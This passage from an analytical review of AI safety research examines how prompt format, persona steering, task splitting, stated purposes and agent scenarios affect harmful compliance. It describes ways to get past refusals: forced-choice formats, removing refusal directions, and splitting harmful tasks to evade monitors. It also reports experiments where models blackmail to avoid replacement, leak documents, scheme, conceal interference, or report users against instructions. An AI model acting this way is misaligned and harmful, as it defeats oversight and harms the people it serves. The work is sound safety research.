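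A request for more detail could also undo the effect of the format. When the Chinese prompts asked for a specific procedure as well as an explanation, Qwen3-Max's rate of harmful answers fell from 66% to 20% and Llama's from 78% to 6%. The average drop across all models was 21 points, although GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 6% to 19%. Perhaps the extra request makes the harmful purpose more obvious. Since Chen and colleagues never made that request without the forced choice, we can't tell whether it lowers the rate in general or only in this format.

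### A rough factorial test for GPT-4o

Two extra prompts in the same study complete a factorial experiment for GPT-4o on the Chinese questions. One asks for an explanation but gives no options, and the other gives options but forbids an explanation. Chen and colleagues used them to find out which part of the format matters and did not analyze the interaction between options and explanations.

| Prompt | Harmful answers |
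|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.0% |
| Explanation only | 8.7% |
| Forced choice only | 30.0% |
| Forced choice and explanation | 31.0% |

If the effects added in percentage points, the rate with both instructions would be 1.0 + 7.7 + 29.0 = 37.7%. The measured rate is 31.0%, but with 300 questions per prompt, the standard error of the 6.7-point difference is about 4 points, so it could be chance. Adding the effects in log-odds predicts 80%, which is far too high. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only three harmful answers out of 300, but even a true baseline of 3% would lower that prediction only to 57%.

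The combined effect of the two changes was no larger than the sum of their separate effects, and much smaller than adding their effects in log-odds would predict. Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o give harmful answers more often when it had no answer options, but made almost no difference when it had them. As with the fragile problems in Qi and colleagues' experiment, the options may already have brought out most of the harmful answers GPT-4o can be made to give, so asking for an explanation could add few more.

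The wording of the prompts limits how much this result can show. Another of the seven formats also asked GPT-4o to choose without asking for an explanation, and it gave a rate of 21.7% instead of 30.0%. With that figure, adding percentage points predicts 29.4%, slightly below the measured rate. Adding log-odds predicts 72%, so the measured rate still falls short of that prediction. Chen and colleagues also say that they didn't count a bare option letter as harmful, yet the prompt that produced 30.0% told GPT-4o to give only the option. Either GPT-4o usually repeated the option's text, or the judges counted bare letters anyway.

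### Training a model to look past the format

If the format and the harmful content act together, training should teach a model to respond to the content. In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals. The model then also refused harmless questions in that format, apparently because it had learned to refuse based on the format alone. When they added an equal number of harmless questions with ordinary answers to the training data, harmful answers fell from 65% to 0% on 60 new harmful questions, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones.

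### Persona and refusal directions

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, changed the internal activity of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to find where in a model a persona has its effect, which can't be determined from refusal rates. They worked with directions, which are fixed patterns in the numbers that make up this activity. They found the refusal direction by subtracting the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They found a "compliant persona" direction similarly, by comparing system prompts that call for full and direct answers with ones that call for evasion.

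If h is the activity at some layer and v is a direction, adding and removing the direction mean

h → h + αv

h → h − (h · v̂)v̂

where α sets the strength and v̂ is v scaled to length one. The second operation removes whatever part of the activity lies along v.

The next table shows how Llama responded to 313 harmful requests. Zhong and Li counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a typical refusal phrase. They counted any other answer as harmful if either of two automated judges classified it as harmful or unsafe. The remaining answers were mostly incoherent or off topic.

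| Change to Llama's activity | Refused | Judged harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Same, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Same, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |
| Same, refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% |
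| Same, persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |

Adding the persona nearly eliminated refusals, but fewer than half of the answers became harmful. Removing a random direction instead of the persona at layer 22 left refusals at 1.6%. The pattern was similar but weaker in Qwen. Refusals fell from 69% to 32% with the persona and returned to 67% when Zhong and Li removed it at layer 20.

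They conclude that the persona acts after the model has computed its refusal and keeps that refusal from affecting the answer. In their account, this is why adding the refusal direction helps only when it is added late.

Much of this timing follows from the design. Zhong and Li added the persona at layer 20, so it could only affect layer 20 and later layers. Removing it at layer 18 is too early to undo anything, and removing it at layer 20 takes out what they had just added. The effect fades at layers 22 and 24, as one would expect if the later layers had already begun to respond to the addition. A persona in a prompt is present from the start and could change the earlier layers too. To learn where such a persona acts, they would have to remove the direction while the model reads a persona prompt.

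The "compliant persona" is also narrow. Some of the system prompts used to find it told the model not to withhold information or replace answers with refusals, so its direction partly represents an instruction not to refuse. Zhong and Li answer that it is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where exact opposites would give −1. But even at such an angle, a strong push along the persona direction, like the one they used, can subtract a good deal of refusal. Partial cancellation would also explain why adding the refusal direction afterwards brought some refusals back.

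### Why the early addition may have failed

The main evidence that strengthening refusal early doesn't help is the failure at layer 14, and that evidence is doubtful. One safety classifier labeled 98% of those answers unsafe, but another judge gave them an average of 0.01 on a 0-to-3 scale of harmful information, compared with 0.61 for answers with the persona alone. Answers with almost no harmful information hardly show a breakdown of safety, and they may have been garbled. Zhong and Li used harmless questions to check that several of their interventions left the models coherent, but they didn't check this one.

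*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Each layer of a model computes a new contribution and adds it to a running total. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a refusal direction estimated from a layer's new contribution produced refusals, while one estimated from the running total made the text degenerate. Whether the researchers applied a given direction to the new contribution or to the running total made no measurable difference. Zhong and Li appear to have estimated their direction from the running total.

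The same study shows that a refusal direction found in one type of model can work in another. Bosco and Srinivasan rotated the internal activity of one model to line up with that of the other, then removed Llama's refusal direction from Falcon-Mamba, which is built quite differently. This made Falcon-Mamba answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They also built a defense that adds the direction whenever a classifier detects a harmful request. It cut the success rate of one kind of manipulation on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5%. But returning a fixed refusal whenever the classifier detected a harmful request worked just as well, so the protection came from the detection.

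### Changing both directions at once

Zhong and Li's data also include a factorial experiment on two remedies, adding the refusal direction at layer 14 and removing the persona direction at layer 22. The persona was added at layer 20 in every condition. The refusal rates are below, with predictions calculated from the remedies' separate effects.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
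| Neither | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Refusal added | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona removed | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Both | 31.9% | 69.3% |
| Both, predicted in points | 86.9% | 66.8% |
| Both, predicted in log-odds | 90.9% | 66.5% |

In Qwen, the effects of the two remedies add up almost exactly, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds, and the difference of about 3 points is well within sampling error. The effects are far from additive in Llama, where the refusal rate with both remedies is 55 percentage points below the rate predicted by adding the effects in percentage points and 59 below the rate predicted by adding them in log-odds.

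In Llama, adding the refusal direction lowered refusals by 54 points when the persona was also removed, and raised them slightly, from about five to eight out of 313, when it wasn't. This looks like a crossover, but so few refusals can't establish that the addition raises them on its own. The large drop may also reflect garbled answers, because the average score for harmful information was zero with both remedies. In both models, the two remedies together restored no more refusals than removing the persona alone. Zhong and Li didn't test removing the persona while adding the refusal direction later, although the later addition had worked much better in Llama.

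## Harmless parts that form a harmful whole

In the persona and format experiments, each prompt contained the whole harmful request. A person can also divide a harmful task into requests that look innocent. Someone planning a burglary might ask in one conversation for a friendly note asking the neighbors about their holiday plans, and in another for the price of renting a van. A model that helps with both has made no mistake, because neither conversation contains the plan.

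Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define such a task formally. An adversary splits a harmful goal h into requests q₁ to qₖ such that

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The requests achieve the goal only together, but individual requests can still be harmful. In one example, an AI agent agrees to send a phishing email long before it completes the larger goal of stealing passwords.

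A model may answer the parts of a task that it would refuse as a whole. This can happen because the model never receives the parts together, so it responds to each one as if it were the only request. It can also happen when all the parts are visible in one prompt or conversation. Only the second case shows that combining the parts changed the model's behavior.

### Requests that never meet in one prompt

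Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early account of this problem in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They combined a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak model that often accepts them but lacks skill. The strong model did the difficult, harmless part of a task, and the weak model did the easy, harmful part.

In one test, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Working alone, Llama 2 70B succeeded in at most 3.3% of 300 cases and Claude 3 Opus in none, but together they succeeded in 42.7%. Other weak models gained less from Claude's help. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24.3% to 49.7%. Mixtral 8x7B's rose from 25.3% to 31.3%, an increase that could be due to chance.

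Adding the separate success rates of Llama and Claude predicts 3.3%, so the outcome shows an interaction of 39 points. Claude's behavior did not change, since it wrote ordinary, secure code when asked for it. When Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus both parts of the task, it never succeeded. The task required both skill, which Claude supplied, and willingness, which Llama supplied.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with newer models and harder tasks. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models usually get wrong. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. When a weak model split each question into smaller ones and combined GPT-5's answers, the rate was 50.6%.

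o3-mini already answered 77.7% of the direct questions correctly, and dividing the questions raised the rate only to 81.2%. Dividing questions that models do not refuse lowered accuracy. The gain for GPT-5 therefore came from avoiding refusals rather than from working in smaller steps.

However, the 49-point rise overstates how much GPT-5 helped. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, but a person who gets a refusal can still guess. If the questions have four options, like those in the benchmark they came from, guessing would score 25% on average, and GPT-5 added about 26 points to that. GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, so many of them can't have looked harmless.

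A safeguard that checks requests one at a time has little evidence of harm when the harm comes from their combination. Brown and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe prompts, scored 0.60 on parts of divided tasks and 0.71 on more conventional attempts to get around refusals.

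Llama 3 70B improved from 0.71 to 0.86 when it judged a user's most suspicious requests together. False alarms still rose considerably when only a small share of a user's requests served the harmful task.

Pramod and colleagues tested detectors on full transcripts of agents working on 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks, each divided into steps. Detectors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95. But all the detectors were poor at raising their first alarm in the right place, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. The transcripts are also artificial, since one language model wrote both the agent's messages and the tool results.

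### A harmful objective scattered through one prompt

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gave the model the whole task. They took 100 harmful requests from a standard test set and presented each in four ways. One version stated the request outright. The others split it into two pieces to combine, three pieces to link in order, or four pieces that made sense only after the model had inferred a missing idea.

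Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. The pieces appeared either alone or at random positions in prompts padded to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens with text from old books.

An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 5. The safety ratio is the share of answers that scored below 5, meaning that they did not fully carry out the harmful request. These are the averages for 15 models:

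| Harmful objective | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two pieces | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three linked pieces | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four pieces and a missing idea | 52% | 40% | 40% |

The average gap across the three split versions is 44 points without added text and 53 points at both longer lengths, each with a margin of about 4 points. Three models showed the same pattern in a repeat with all 520 requests in the test set.

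The models differed widely. Here the columns for split objectives average the three versions:

| Model | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Split, no added text | Split, 16,000 | Split, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
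| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that longer contexts widen the safety gap between stated objectives and split ones, where the harm must be inferred. This holds in percentage points but not in log-odds. From the shortest to the longest prompts, the average safety ratio fell by 5 points for stated objectives and 14 for split ones. In log-odds, the stated objectives fell by at least 1.8, even if their true starting rate was only 99%, and the split ones fell by 0.55.

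The averages also hide differences between models. GPT-oss-120b and its smaller version accounted for nearly half of the decline for split objectives, and Qwen's safety ratio rose with length.

The gap between stated and split objectives doesn't depend on the scale in this way, because it appears at every length. But it doesn't measure an interaction between the pieces. Measuring that would require prompts with some pieces missing, which would also help show how many pieces must be considered together.

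### Failing to infer the objective, or inferring it and complying

A model could go wrong by not putting the pieces together, by putting them together without recognizing the harm, or by recognizing the harm and complying anyway. The first can't be the main problem, because an answer counts as unsafe only if it carries out the original request.

Fu and colleagues also split harmless tasks in the same way and tested whether three models could reconstruct them. Accuracy was between 95% and 100% in every split condition. In the longest prompts, Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed at least 95% of the harmless tasks, and its safety ratio was 2% for harmful objectives split into two or three pieces. Every accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about twenty tasks per condition, but that is enough to rule out widespread failure to reconstruct the tasks.

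The same check casts some doubt on the near-perfect results for stated objectives. When a harmless task was stated outright in 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-20b got it right only 75% of the time. If it overlooked harmful requests as often as it failed the harmless task, those cases counted as safe even though the model hadn't refused anything.

The split versions may also contain more information than the original request. In a published example, the original is a general request for a program that attacks a computer system, while the pieces already describe how one such attack works. An answer that mostly arranged those facts into steps received the top score for harm. If other examples are similar, some of the gap exists because only the split versions give a model material to reorganize.

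The scoring can also make answers look safer than they are. One answer explained an attack step by step and told the reader to use the knowledge responsibly. It scored 4, so it counted as safe.

Fu and colleagues classified the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b on split objectives at 16,000 tokens to see where models went wrong. They varied its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it writes before answering.

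| Reasoning effort | Safe | Did not recognize the harm | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

In 78% of the failures at low reasoning effort, the model put together the objective but did not recognize that it was harmful. At high effort that share was 57%, and in the remaining failures the model gave a warning but complied anyway. More reasoning reduced both kinds of failure. This breakdown covers only one model, and written reasoning is an imperfect record of what determines an answer.

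More reasoning improved safety most in long prompts. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio from 72% to 92% without added text, and from 12% to 63% at 64,000 tokens. The gain was larger at 64,000 tokens in both percentage points (51 against 20) and log-odds (2.5 against 1.5), so effort and length interact on both scales.

The distance between the pieces mattered for one of two models. At medium effort, GPT-oss-120b averaged 86% when the pieces were next to each other and 68% when they were spread through the text. GPT-oss-20b averaged 74% and 72%. Whether the pieces appeared near the beginning, middle or end made little difference in a test on GPT-oss-120b.

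### A system prompt that asks about combined harm

Fu and colleagues then added a system prompt that told three models to consider the possible harm of the combined information before answering. They also measured how often the models completely refused 100 benign queries on sensitive subjects, at all three prompt lengths.

| Model | Safety ratio, split objectives: without → with | Benign queries refused: without → with |
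|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

These results are evidence against Usama and Chang's conclusion that models don't act deeply on safety prompts. They also show that the models could use the information in the pieces when an instruction directed them to it.

Greater caution alone can't explain the result for GPT-4.1. If the prompt had only lowered the model's threshold for refusing, signal detection theory predicts that the refusal rate on benign queries would have risen to about 39% as the safety ratio rose from 20% to 76%, but it stayed below 4%. For the other two models, the same calculation suggests that both the threshold and the ability to separate harmful from benign requests changed.

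The comparison is rough because the two measures treat partial answers differently. A partial answer to a harmful objective counts as safe, while a partial answer to a benign query does not count as a refusal. Some of the apparent improvement could come from models giving more partial answers to everything.

Additional safety training had a greater drawback, because the models refused many benign prompts. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one trained with SafePATH and the other with STAR-1. SafePATH raised the safety ratio on split objectives from 34% to 82%, but it also raised refusals of benign prompts from 1.6% to 41%. STAR-1 raised the safety ratio to only 55%, with 36% of benign prompts refused. By the same rough calculation, both versions separated harmful from benign requests less well than the original model, although the benign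 prompts came from a different benchmark.

### The stated purpose of a divided task

In a conversation, a model sees the earlier requests as well as the latest one, so a task split across requests gradually becomes visible. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested 14 models on such conversations in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. Each conversation had twelve fixed prompts covering six stages of a fraud, from planning to expansion.

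Mai and colleagues compared two versions of a task, both divided into harmless-looking questions in the same way. One version stated a criminal purpose, and the other gave a legitimate-sounding one, such as security research. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the stated purpose and doesn't test their claim that dividing requests increased assistance.

The legitimate purpose raised the average score by 0.86 on a six-point scale of how directly usable the answers were. But 88.5% of all responses scored 1 or 2, meaning they were refusals or generic information of little use to a criminal.

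The increase ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the model. Mai and colleagues call the effect additive and independent of each model's safeguards. Their regression assumes this, because it includes no interaction between model and purpose and so gives every model the same shift in log-odds. The increases in points differ because the models start from different scores.

The regression let the effect of purpose vary with the type of fraud. The difference was largest for identity theft, where the average score was 1.17 with a criminal purpose and 1.89 with a legitimate one. The experiment didn't include a version with no stated purpose, so it can't show whether the legitimate purpose made models more helpful or the criminal one made them refuse.

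Some models did detect what the requests had in common. In one run, a reasoning model refused because the progression of requests suggested malicious intent. In another run with the same prompt, the model gave the technical details and noted that they had both legitimate and harmful uses.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In a real espionage campaign, attackers divided their work into separate tasks and gave Claude a false professional purpose for it. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to break into computer systems.

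Brown and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a cyberattack that used Claude as an example of attackers spreading misuse over requests that look harmless separately. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, which summarizes the report in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, the attackers presented their work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, against about 30 targets. Qasim (2025) writes in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the targets included government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and that the attackers breached a small number of them.

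The campaign used divided work and a false purpose only together, so it shows that the combination worked at least some of the time, but not how much each part contributed. Dividing the work may have been enough by itself, because many steps of an intrusion resemble ordinary security work. So may the false purpose, because security firms do attack systems with their owners' permission. Or each may have failed without the other. Choosing between these explanations would take a factorial experiment on the same work, whole or divided, with and without the false purpose.

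Mai and colleagues provide the closest comparison, but their study doesn't supply the missing evidence. Their tasks concerned fraud, and they never tested a task without dividing it. They also compared a legitimate purpose with an admission of crime, which a real attacker would have no reason to make.

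## Goals, threats and permission to act: agent experiments and the Grok incident

In the refusal experiments and the espionage campaign, somebody wanted the harmful result. An agent can also do harm that nobody requested if its instructions and situation give it a reason to. Because there is no harmful request to refuse in these cases, researchers count how often the agent takes the harmful action.

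In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described such tests on 16 models. The model plays Alex, an agent that handles email for a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, the emails reveal that an executive is having an affair, which Alex could threaten to expose. In the espionage scenario, Alex has access to a military contractor's confidential blueprints, and a competitor asks for them.

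### An assigned goal and a threat of replacement

Anthropic varied whether Alex faced a threat and whether it had a goal that conflicted with the company's strategy. With the threat, the emails said that a new model would replace Alex that day. Without it, they clearly said that Alex would stay. With the goal conflict, the system prompt gave Alex a goal, such as serving American interests, while the company was turning to a global strategy. Without the conflict, Alex had no assigned goal and no disagreement with the company.

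When neither factor was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked documents, in one of its 100 runs. The table gives rates for nine of the models, based on 100 runs per condition, and averages across all 16.

| Model | Blackmail, threat only | Blackmail, both | Leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86% | 96% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 95% | 100% |
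| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 51% | 80% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 79% | 17% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 6% | 67% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 65% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 80% | 99% |
| Average of all 16 | 33% | 62% | 60% |

A single factor was often enough to cause harmful behavior. The threat alone led nine of the 16 models to blackmail in at least a quarter of runs, and the goal conflict alone led every model to leak documents at least sometimes. Claude Opus 4 leaked more often with both factors (96%) than with the goal conflict alone (57%).

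These rates don't establish an interaction, because each scenario lacks one of the four conditions. The blackmail scenario lacks the goal conflict without the threat. Given a rate of zero when neither factor is present, the interaction in percentage points is the rate with both factors minus the rates with each alone. For Claude Opus 4, that is 10 points minus the missing rate, so there would be no interaction if the goal conflict alone caused blackmail in 10% of runs. For GPT-4.1, the missing rate would have to be 80%.

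The factors are also not fully separate. In the threat-only condition, the replacement has the same priorities as Alex but performs better. Adding the goal conflict gives the replacement the opposite goals, which changes what the threat means and may account for part of GPT-4.1's jump from 0% to 80%. Anthropic could have isolated that part by keeping the conflict with the company but giving the replacement Alex's goals.

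Even the threat-only condition may have hinted at a goal. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes Wyatt Walls, an outside tester whose results suggested that the model's self-preservation depended on a single line of the system prompt about its ability to continue pursuing its goals. If that line appeared in every condition, the experiment never tested the threat by itself.

### Three models tested in all four conditions

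*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* supplies the missing condition for three smaller models, using Anthropic's blackmail scenario and again 100 runs per condition.

| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 28% | 18% | 3% |

The interaction is 27 percentage points for Gemma and 18 for Ministral, both far larger than sampling error would explain. Llama's three cases of blackmail could be due to chance.

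The researchers conclude that a model needs both a reason to act and the urgency of an imminent shutdown. That may be right, but the table doesn't rule out effects that add in log-odds. If Gemma's true rates were 0.05% with neither factor, 1% with the goal conflict and 2% with the threat, adding the effects in log-odds would predict 29% with both. A hundred runs per condition could easily produce the observed 0%, 0% and 1% at those low rates. Distinguishing this from a true requirement for both factors would take thousands of runs in the three low-rate conditions.

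A keyword search found that Gemma's output raised the idea of using the affair as leverage in 90% of runs with the goal conflict alone and in 95% with both the goal conflict and the threat. The threat mainly affected how often Gemma then acted on the idea.

*From 8B to Frontier* (May 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that a larger model, DeepSeek Chat, blackmailed in 24% of runs with the threat alone and 72% with both factors. So even if the small models blackmail only when both factors are present, that is not true of all models.

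### A test where the goal does most of the work

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) crossed two similar factors in 400 scenarios where an agent has an ordinary task to finish. The factors were a long-term goal in the prompt and pressure, such as a warning that the agent would be replaced if it failed. They counted how often the agent schemed, meaning it covertly pursued a goal of its own or one that conflicted with the task.

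With neither factor, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. The goal alone brought the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models for which Ruan and colleagues give figures, and adding pressure to the goal raised it only a little more. That small increase is roughly what we would expect if the effects were additive in either log-odds or percentage points. For example, if pressure alone raises a rate from 27% to 32%, the same shift in log-odds would raise a rate of 77% to 81%, and the same shift in points would raise it to 82%.

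The agents' goals help explain why the threat mattered so little here. One agent, which audits a bank's security, has the long-term goal of gaining lasting access and making the bank dependent on it so that it stays in use. A goal like that already gives the agent the motive for self-preservation that a threat would supply. It also comes close to requesting the misconduct, whereas an instruction to serve American interests does not mention blackmail.

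The size of the goal's effect is doubtful for two other reasons. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a goal and a hint, which favors scenarios where goals lead to scheming. They also had a language model judge the transcripts, and reasoning about the long-term goal was enough to meet half of its definition of scheming. Measured against human judgments, this judge had an accuracy and a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%, which is possible only if it flagged every transcript in the comparison, including the roughly one in six that people considered innocent.

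### Safety rules and permissive lines

Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 three rules that prohibited endangering people, using personal affairs as leverage and disclosing confidential information. With these rules, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and the leak rate from 96% to 75% when both the threat and the goal conflict were present.

In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, safety instructions reduced blackmail from 28% to 15% for Gemma and from 18% to 8% for Ministral. The researchers describe the effect as equally strong at every model size, because the rate fell by about half in each case. Measured in odds, however, the effect was much stronger for Claude Opus 4. The instructions divided its odds of blackmail by 41, compared with 2.2 for Gemma and 2.5 for Ministral.

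The same researchers tried the opposite instruction, adding lines telling the agent to use everything available, including personal information about important people, and saying that "all strategies are acceptable" in pursuing its main objective. Ministral's blackmail rate rose from 18% to 68% and Gemma's from 28% to 61%. Phi-4, a Microsoft model that had never blackmailed, did so once in a hundred runs.

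They added the permissive lines only when the goal conflict and the threat were both present. They tested five of the eight possible combinations of these three factors, so the results can't show whether permission would replace the threat or have no effect until the agent has a motive. They also never gave a model the safety rules and the permissive lines together, although a real system prompt could easily contain both if different people wrote its parts.

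### Results on 2026 models

*From 8B to Frontier* covers 22 models, and the effect of a safety instruction varied widely among them. The instruction lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's blackmail rate from 95% to 10%, while DeepSeek Chat's rate was 72% without it and 74% with it.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the instruction lowered leaks from 54% to 12% and blackmail from 99% to 64%. The researchers conclude that it worked dramatically on leaks and barely on blackmail. Measured in odds, however, the effect on blackmail was larger, since the instruction divided the odds of blackmail by 56 and the odds of a leak by 9. The researchers' suggestion that the model's training neglected blackmail therefore doesn't follow from these figures.

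GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each blackmailed in at most 1% of runs under every instruction tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs with the standard prompt. The low rates are a large improvement on Claude Opus 4's 96%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly identified the scenario as a test, and the scenario had been public for almost a year. The low rates are also too close to zero to show much about how instructions interact.

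Recent models still take actions nobody requested when tested in new scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in charge of a fictional AI project that was about to remove another model's ability to express certain views about itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, and both always did so openly.

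In this scenario, the agent has already objected, the project leader has restricted where it can post, and the work is due to start that night. Any of these details might matter only when another is present. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario as a whole and deliberately looked for failures, so the rates show that the conduct can happen but not which part of the setup causes it.

### Reporting to outsiders

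Unrequested action can also be well meant. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a founder closing his company asks an agent to send investors a misleading notice about their final payment. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and reported it to the lawyer handling the closure. The founder told the model to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors not to rely on the notice.

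SnitchBench, a benchmark by Theo Browne, tests how readily models report wrongdoing to the authorities. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM* that Browne took the idea from Anthropic's finding that Claude 4 might report a user if told to "take initiative" and shown evidence of wrongdoing. The benchmark varies both the instruction (to act tamely or boldly) and the tools (email or a command line).

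This design is well suited to testing whether a bold instruction matters more when reporting is easy, but some models reach the maximum rate. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reports that Grok 4 with the bold instruction contacted the government in every run with either tool. It contacted the media in 90% of runs with email and 100% with the command line. Changing the tool can't raise a rate that is already 100%, so any interaction for government contact would have to appear as a lower rate under the tame instruction.

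### What xAI blamed for the Grok incident

In July 2025, a change of instructions affected Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages, some of them praising Hitler.

The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* reproduces much of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code that feeds the bot brought back outdated instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new system prompt.

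A further part of the explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, describes how xAI looked for the cause. It ran "multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the main culprits". An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what changes without it. xAI then named three lines as responsible:

- one telling Grok to speak bluntly, without fear of offending politically correct people
- one telling it to work out the "tone, context and language" of the post and match them in its reply
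- one telling it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the original post had already covered

xAI claimed that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce leanings that users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the thread. It singled out the line about tone as the reason Grok followed earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

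### Whether the three lines acted together

xAI's account of the tone line describes an interaction between an instruction and the posts in the thread, not between two instructions. Matching the tone of a friendly post is harmless, and a hateful post need not produce a hateful reply. According to xAI, the harm arose when Grok followed the instruction to match tone and the posts were hateful.

Whether the three lines also depended on each other is unclear, because xAI blamed them as a group and published no rates. Several explanations fit its statement, and each predicts different ablation results:

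| What produces hateful replies | With one line removed | With only one line kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the lines | They continue | They continue |
| The tone line alone | They stop only if it was the tone line | They continue only if it is the tone line |
| All three lines together | They stop | They stop |
| A separate contribution from each line | They become less frequent | They become rarer still |

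Removing lines one at a time would not establish joint causation. If hateful replies became rare whichever line xAI removed, the three lines might be jointly necessary, or each might multiply the odds by a large fixed factor. To distinguish these two explanations, xAI would have to publish the rate of hateful replies for all eight combinations of the three lines, on the same threads. Running each combination on both hateful and ordinary threads would make sixteen conditions and also test the claim about tone.

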